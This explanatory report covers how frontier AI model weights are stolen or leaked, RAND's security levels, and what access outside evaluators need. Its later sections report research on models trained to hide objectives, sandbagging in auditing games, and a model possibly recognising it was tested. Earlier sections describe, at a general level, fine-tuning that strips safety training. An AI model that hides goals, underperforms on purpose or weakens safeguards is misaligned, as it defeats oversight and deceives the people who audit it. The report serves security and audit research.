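# Protecting AI model weights while giving outside researchers access

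## Model weights, theft, diffusion and outside research

Model weights are the numbers that a machine-learning model acquires in training. RAND (2024), the American research institute, defines them as "the learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive data sets". A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, consists of a design that specifies which calculations to carry out and in what order, and a very long list of weights that those calculations use. The weights hold nearly everything a developer pays for in training. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone with the file and the hardware to run it can use the model.

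Companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models' answers over the internet. Outside researchers have good reasons to examine these models closely, such as checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether the company's safety claims are true. But the closer their access, the more could leak through a mistake or a betrayal. Arrangements meant to let researchers study a model properly without giving them a copy include controlled interfaces, caps on outgoing data, special hardware, contracts and supervised visits. Statistical offices, arms inspectors and pathogen laboratories have handled versions of the same problem for much longer.

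### The file and what its holder can do

The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes that store each one. For one trillion weights at one byte each:

10¹² weights × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, also a common format, and 500 gigabytes at half a byte. A trillion is an assumed round number, since developers of closed models rarely publish the count. Files of these sizes fit on a portable drive from an ordinary electronics shop. Such a drive could hold a closed model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

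Running a model is harder than carrying a copy of its weights. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding a terabyte of weights takes thirteen of them. Most hobbyists therefore couldn't run a very large model, but a company, a state or a criminal group that can rent machines could.

Anyone who holds the weights and has enough chips can run the model without an account, a usage log or monitoring by a company. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new examples they choose, and remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that screen questions and answers on the developer's servers, so a copied file doesn't include them. The rest are refusal behaviors trained into the weights, and a holder can remove them with more training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI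 models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards on a model in a user's own hands "effectively meaningless".

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites experiments in which models lost their safety training after fine-tuning, whether or not the fine-tuning was meant to be harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has, so a little more training brings them back. Their remedy is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that there is less of it to bring back.

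### Logits, activations, gradients

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change from one prompt to the next. Researchers read the activations for signs of what the model is representing.

At the end of the pass the model assigns a raw score, a logit, to every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

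*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

If only two tokens were possible, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. An ordinary user sees only the token the system draws. A researcher who can read the logits, or the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities), can get the 12% directly instead of estimating it by asking the same question many times.

Gradients belong to training. Given some measure of error, the "loss" *L*, the gradient records how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training then nudges every weight *w* in the direction that lowers the loss:

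*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small step size. Fine-tuning repeats this step on new data. A full gradient has one number for every weight, so it is as long as the weight file itself, which gives some idea of why a security team might hesitate to hand gradients out.

### Black box, grey box, white box

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outsiders' access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, researchers send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as log-probabilities, or the ability to fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives them full use of the model's activations, gradients and logits, and lets them fine-tune it with a loss they designed.

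The paper then defines three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining a kind of access with an amount of background information and a period of time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Model access | Examples of information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs; the model's written reasoning; versions from different points in training; a version without refusal training; safety filters switched off | Standing instructions given to the model; topics left out of training; the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
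| AL2 | Fine-tuning on any data; control over how tokens are drawn; log-probabilities; filter responses | Tool configurations; detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss; direct access to the safety filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

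Black-box access at AL1 offers much more than a subscription to the public chatbot. A version without refusal training answers questions that the commercial product declines, so an evaluator can tell whether the model is unable to answer or has been trained to refuse. The access categories also overlap. Charnock and colleagues list activations under both grey-box and white-box access, which differ in how much of the activations the researcher can see and whether the researcher can change them. Even with white-box access, the weights can stay on the developer's servers. The researcher sends instructions to those servers, which compute the gradients and return them.

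The paper bases the three levels on its reading of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies for "appropriate" external access without defining the term. In practice, access has fallen short of even AL1, the least demanding level. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no case of outside evaluators piloting white-box methods on a closed model, but they relied on public information, and companies may have allowed more in private.

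### Three ways to lose control

Theft means taking a copy of the weights without permission, whether by an outsider or an insider. RAND grades defences against theft on five security levels, from those meant to stop amateurs to those meant to stop the most capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Thefts could still have gone unreported, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice, or may choose not to disclose the theft.

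Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company first reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). By November, it said the breach had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers (quoted in Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*). Intruders breached the company again on 24 October through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

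林 takes "incomplete models" to mean incomplete model weights, which could be half-trained models or fragments of finished ones. The difference matters because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), which models an attacker smuggling weights out of a data centre, assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The evidence is not strong enough to call Fireworks the first confirmed weight theft, but the case does show that weights can be exposed at a supplier as well as at the company that trained them.

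Onward leakage happens without a break-in, when someone with permission to hold a copy of the weights passes it on or fails to guard it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. The developer's own security does little to prevent this, because any careless recipient can leak the weights. Knowledge can leak in the same way. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry what they learn at one to another.

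Distillation is training a second model on the outputs of a first. The second model gains abilities from the first but has its own weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, ThePrint had reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from some 3,500 accounts. That peak works out to roughly 800 exchanges per account per day, far more than a person would normally have with a chatbot.

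These counts all come from the party making the complaint. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that nobody has independently published logs or training data to support the most recent accusations, which concern OpenAI's model, and that Moonshot has denied building its models by distillation. The Chinese government also rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Nobody seriously disputes that the technique works. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new defences cut the harvested data by around 90 to 99%, but the company concedes in CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* that it has yet to face a very sophisticated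 and persistent attempt to get around them. Anthropic also cannot prevent some of the leakage, because buyers collect logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware.

Distillation needs only black-box access, so even perfect security for the weights would not stop it. But as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can still respond. Anthropic says it often bans the accounts behind a distillation campaign within two hours of its start.

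A developer cannot switch off a leaked weights file. The file runs on its holder's machines without contacting the developer, every copy works as well as the original, and each holder can make more. The developer can get download pages taken down and sue people it can identify, but it cannot check that copies are gone from disks it has no access to. A later safety fix reaches only the developer's own version. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, concludes that after public release there is no way to roll back all existing copies.

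### The outsiders

Contracted evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous abilities, usually shortly before release and by agreement with the developer. They want time to test and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. They also want to know how their results compare with the developer's, but they may have to rely on what the developer tells them. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones.

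Government institutes do similar tests so that their governments learn of dangers early. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, long known as CAISI but called CAISSI in an October 2026 CNN Chile report. They are particularly interested in whether safeguards hold under attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safety filters. They have also shared details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses, which would also help an attacker.

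Auditors would have a wider brief, though this kind of auditing is still mostly a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent firms to verify what AI companies claim about safety and security, much as accountants verify financial statements. Besides model internals, these auditors would ask for governance records, details of how computing power is allocated, and interviews with staff. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, separate from AL1 to AL3, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the top level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues say is not yet feasible.

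Academics mostly want to understand how models work, and to publish in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. That requires the same model to stay available after the company has replaced it. Many of them work instead on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect without the developer's permission. The institutes can do the same. The American one tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and rated it the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. But closed models are on average more capable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so outsiders tend to have the least access to the models that most need inspecting.

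### Who controls the readable copy

A model calculates every answer from its weights, and an ordinary processor can calculate only with numbers it can read. Testing a model therefore normally requires a readable copy of the weights in some machine's memory while the test runs. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor changes who can access that copy, but the processor still has to read it.

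Any arrangement for outside research has to specify who controls the machine that holds the readable copy of the model, and what may leave that machine. If the researcher controls it, they can run any test, but they can also leak the whole model. If the developer controls it, the file stays in place, but the developer decides which tests to allow and may see the researcher's questions, which an evaluator might prefer to keep private. Even then, the researcher needs to take results off the machine, and those results contain information about the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities alone can be enough to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

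## How weights are stolen and how security is graded

Much of the vocabulary of weight security comes from one report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). It catalogues ways of stealing weights, sorts attackers by their resources and defines the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match those groups of attackers. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at companies building the most capable models and six who worked on information security for national security agencies. They also looked for real attacks on other computer systems that had used the same methods.

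### Nine kinds of attack

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, using stolen passwords or other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less well protected copy. A fifth covers attacks particular to AI, including distillation, because RAND treats mimicking a model as a threat, as well as copying its file.

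The remaining four are eavesdropping and other indirect ways into data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means bribing, threatening or planting people. RAND's human intelligence category also includes access that the organisation has approved, so it could cover an outside researcher with a legitimate login.

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A locked data centre won't stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights, and carefully vetting engineers won't protect a forgotten copy on a badly configured server.

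### Attackers and their chances

RAND defines five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprint the definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Who might be in it | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
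| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

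Insiders are hard to classify because a disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a criminal group but starts with access the group would have to gain. RAND groups the two together because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap.

The experts then rated how likely each class was to succeed with each vector, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each rating applies to a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. For example, RAND gives an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software used to train and run the model, and the most capable state more than 80%.

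Because the ratings are for one operation, low chances can add up. If ten amateurs tried independently and each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The ratings are informed guesses. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. The risk from states may be higher than the ratings, because many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

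### From ratings to levels

RAND assigned the defences against each vector to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that vector, then adjusted the lists with its experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for states, so a company defending only against criminals could reasonably ignore them.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is roughly the multi-factor login and access logs that a company gets from a reputable cloud provider. At SL2, the company keeps the weights on servers rather than laptops and tracks every copy on its network. SL3 is the first level meant to withstand insiders. The company gives fewer people access and requires them to work through software that makes copying harder.

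At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone, so hardware must enforce the critical protections, including encryption of the weights while the processor uses them. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except those in use for customers, and everyone who enters is supervised. RAND also wants several independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

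Even with eight layers of protection, claims about a system's security are cautious. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND thought that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company could not secure them without cutting the number sharply, perhaps to the low tens, in which case five visiting researchers would be a large addition. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's partial answer is to restrict the interface, so that more people can use the weights without being able to copy them.

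### SL3 as a to-do list

In May 2024 RAND urged AI companies to prioritise seven measures, including giving fewer people access to model weights, setting up programmes to detect insider threats, and having outside specialists simulate attacks. None was widely used at the time, though RAND thought companies could put all seven in place within a year.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is much more detailed. It contains 262 controls, adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) general catalogue for information systems. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and are designed for a company to install in stages over six to twelve months. A company that installed them all would have a defence against organised crime and insiders, but could not assume that it was safe from a foreign intelligence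 service.

RAND's 2024 benchmarks for SL2 include restricting and logging visits to data centres, keeping guests on a separate network and disabling guest accounts whenever possible. RAND assumes no hostile insiders at SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 fills that gap with an insider-threat programme and sign-off by more than one person for sensitive access. Staff and software watch for unusual use of the weights, and employees know they are being watched. Guards sweep the premises for unauthorised devices, and the company's hired attackers must test insider attacks too. An outside researcher could work under all these rules, because SL3 already makes the company's own staff use a restricted interface.

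### Planning for a billion-dollar attacker

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, version 0.1, focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an OC5 attacker, with the equivalent of 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which would make its models worth stealing even if it never sold access to them. They also want to protect the models' inputs and outputs, along with the research behind them.

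The draft relies on an air gap, meaning the network used to develop and run protected models has no connection to any outside network. The network can span several buildings, and the links between them pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one is compromised. Within this network, even more isolated networks called Weight Enclaves hold the weights, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

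Any machine that can reach protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a room built to an adapted version of the US government's rules for handling intelligence secrets. Red Zones have no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows. Shielding blocks radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else.

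Thiergart and colleagues sort staff by their access into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company also interviews the person and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Obligations also increase with the level. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 must give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

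The draft lets only people at SenL-5 enter a Red Zone unescorted, and it requires two authorised people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. A visiting researcher would presumably need an escort too. Research on a model's internals has to happen inside a Weight Enclave, where the draft prohibits interactive coding, and researchers would have to submit each program for testing and signing before it could run. This would make exploratory work hard, because the result of one experiment usually suggests the next.

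The two-person rule also covers operations on the weights. If each custodian had an independent 1% chance of working for an adversary, the chance that both did would be one in 10,000. But a state with a billion dollars might well recruit both, in which case the chances are not independent. The NIST guidance reproduced in the draft suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for this threat. An employer can check only the sources the law allows, and they call such vetting "inherently limited". They suggest that companies may need classified government contracts, information from government or new legal powers, but leave the question open. If a developer cannot be sure of its long-serving staff, it will have even more trouble vetting an evaluator who comes for a few weeks.

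### Know-how is harder to lock up

A perfectly guarded weight file would still leave the company's methods exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights: the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over a year that comes to:

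2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

So a year of better methods was worth nearly three times as much computing power.

A company can keep weights on a few servers and watch for large transfers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some can be explained in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which was both enormously valuable and compact. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte for months would not stop someone from sending a paragraph or remembering an idea.

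The two assets are also useful to different thieves. Someone who steals weights can run the model right away. To benefit from a stolen training method, a thief needs chips, data and engineers, but can keep using it to train new models.

The report identifies 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as reading over someone's shoulder or drawing a secret out in conversation. It drew on a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, who gave human intelligence the highest priority. They judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs because these usually rely on a defender's mistake, such as an exposed password.

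The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels to match the five classes of attacker. Compartmentalisation starts at the second level as an informal need-to-know habit. By the fifth, nobody is allowed to work across the most sensitive compartments, and staff face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned the need for expensive physical protections, which most experts from the intelligence world considered essential.

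This complicates outside research, because to test a model properly, an evaluator may need to know how the company trained it. Escorts and encrypted hardware can keep the evaluator from taking the weights, but they can't keep the evaluator from remembering the training details.

### The Ding case and the record of leaks

Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, stole know-how by copying confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account for about a year, starting in May 2022. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Published descriptions of the files do not mention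 model weights.

Ding was meanwhile promoting his own AI company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

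The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. The sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

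Ding got a long way with only a job at Google and a cloud account. RAND's framework would put him in OC3 because he was an insider, so SL2 defences would not have been designed to stop him. The case is weaker evidence about weight theft, because uploading a terabyte is much more conspicuous than uploading some documents.

There is still no clear case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights, though it is uncertain what the Fireworks AI intruders took. RAND did, however, count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The two models were LLaMA and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

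### Who decides what level a company has reached

AI companies have published policies that require stronger security for more dangerous models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, set precautions according to a model's capabilities. Such policies often define security levels by the attackers the company should be able to stop. When RAND reviewed them in 2024, they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

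RAND describes the benchmarks for its security levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it warns that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial. A company's claim to be at SL3 is therefore its own opinion, unless an outsider has examined its systems and published the result. A claim to be at SL4 would be even harder to interpret, because some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

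The 2026 documents give only a rough idea of where the industry stands. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower insight levels, but this is a guess rather than an audit finding. Thiergart and colleagues find that current AI chips lack security features that SL5 requires, so a developer using those chips could not meet the draft standard, however good its physical security. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but, according to the acknowledgments, do not necessarily endorse all of it.

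Enforcement would require a body with the power to inspect. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce their security standards, with the aim of doing something similar for AI developers. The independent auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would also check companies' claims about security. But checking security also requires giving outsiders access. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, companies hire an elite outside team to attack their systems and give that team the design and the code.

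## What outside researchers need to see, and the risk each kind of access adds

The access an outside researcher needs depends on what they want to find out. Someone testing whether a model can help plan a cyberattack can learn a lot by prompting it. Someone who wants to know whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it may have to retrain the model and see whether the ability comes back.

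| Research task | Access that makes it possible | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Queries to a version that doesn't refuse | Log-probabilities make estimates more precise |
| Testing safeguards | Queries with the filters on and off | Filter scores and gradients make attacks stronger |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Activations | Changing the activations shows which ones affect the answer |
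| Fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities | Training the model on the researcher's own data | A custom loss lets the researcher aim at one behaviour |
| Checking a developer's claims | Internal test reports, training details, code | Access to the model lets the researcher repeat the tests |

Log-probabilities help most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model picks a dangerous option once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times will probably never see it:

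0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If the choice comes down to a single token, the log-probabilities would reveal the small chance after one query.

Researchers testing safeguards need to know which one stopped an answer. If a filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, the model itself may have no defence against an attacker who gets past the filter.

To check a company's claims, outside researchers need documents as well as access to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access to such documents "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Charnock and colleagues point out that the documents can show whether a company tested its model for dangers only with the safeguards on, which would make the model look safer than it is.

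### The case against black-box testing

Most third-party evaluators still get only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this was not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because there are too many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different 20-token prompts is:

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

That is far more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction, so they tend to find the problems they thought to look for. They could easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained the model to show only after a secret phrase. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

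Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which a researcher can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. In their comparison, this permits every technique that full white-box access permits, including fine-tuning and attacks guided by gradients. It would need an interface that gives researchers this much freedom without leaking the weights, which would be hard to engineer.

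Developers have not always agreed that outside researchers need to see a system's internals. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should get at least black-box access, because black-box testing shows how a system behaves in practice, works on any design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since the minimum can still be too little for some audits. The disagreement is over which audits need more than black-box access.

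*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises a 2023 report by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager on what researchers need from structured access, meaning use of a model through a controlled interface. Bucknall and Trager distinguished between sampling from a model, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it, because each has different security implications. They also noted "little clarity" about which functions would be most useful to researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each already offered some of the simpler functions, letting users choose between some methods of drawing tokens and adjust the settings.

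### Tampering with a model to test it

The best evidence for fine-tuning access comes from experiments on unlearning, or training a model to lose chosen knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used eight methods to suppress biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They tested 65 resulting versions.

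They then tried 11 attacks to recover the knowledge. Five changed only the prompt, and six modified the activations or weights. The scores below are from a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Version of the model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
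| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had removed almost all the knowledge, but one who could fine-tune the model would find most of it still there. The fine-tuning attacks took little compute, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood them much better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had difficulty producing fluent text.

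The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also supplied attacks that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 models.

These experiments directly measure the danger from an open-weight or stolen model. They are weaker evidence about a closed model, because ordinary users usually can't tamper with it. A successful fine-tuning attack on a closed model shows only what a cleverer prompt might one day extract. Che and colleagues recommend treating that result as a cautious estimate, which could overstate the risk. They also tested how well the results of some attacks predicted the success of the worst prompt attack. Adding tampering attacks to the predictors gave a useful but modest gain, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

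### Looking for hidden objectives

A harder test of access is to give a model a hidden objective and see which auditors can find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in a 2025 auditing game run by Anthropic, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to queries did not. The result supports deeper access, but the training data might have helped the successful team more than the weights did.

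Games like this also produce few data points. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game with ten models and one team of investigators. Some of the models were sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than they could. The team could not repeat the game once they knew the answers, so there was no way to calculate a detection rate. Several techniques looked promising only after the game ended and the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

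Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided the problem of small numbers by using an AI system as the investigator. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

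It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also black-box. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group, but made little difference on others. One such tool, which tried to push the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

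This is the strongest evidence against assuming that deeper access always helps, but it partly measures how well one AI investigator uses its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes did not use a helpful tool, treated noise as evidence, or failed to reach a correct guess from good evidence. Skilled people might get more from the same activations. The winning black-box tools also need more than a chat window, because the researcher must be able to give the model raw text or write the beginning of its reply.

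### When more queries can replace deeper access

If a developer refuses to show a model's internals, an auditor might ask for more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues tested whether that would work. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied the probe's size, how many queries it had and how far into the model it had access, then looked for different combinations that performed equally well.

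The first task was to estimate a fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a model gives one group an average score of 0.62 and another 0.55, the gap is 0.07. Across 1,650 small models, extra queries and larger probes mattered more for measuring this gap than access to internals did. That makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

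In the second task, the probe had to detect when a developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access was decisive, and the early layers helped most, presumably because they preserve the most detail about the real input. In the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four large language models, and most of the benefit came with the first hidden layer the probe could see. On kinds of lies the probe had not trained on, more access did not always help, though a larger probe did.

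Extra queries are therefore a reasonable substitute when the auditor trusts the answers, but a poor one when the developer might be faking the answers, which is when an independent audit matters most. The exact trade-offs may not carry over to real audits, because the models in the fairness test took only five inputs each and a better auditing method might need fewer queries and less access.

### How long evaluators get

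Evaluators can do less with any of this access when they have little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat a test that failed.

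The results can also be hard to interpret. Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived, but was concerned that the model might have recognised it was being tested. Full transcripts of the developer's own tests could help settle such questions, if the evaluators had time to read them.

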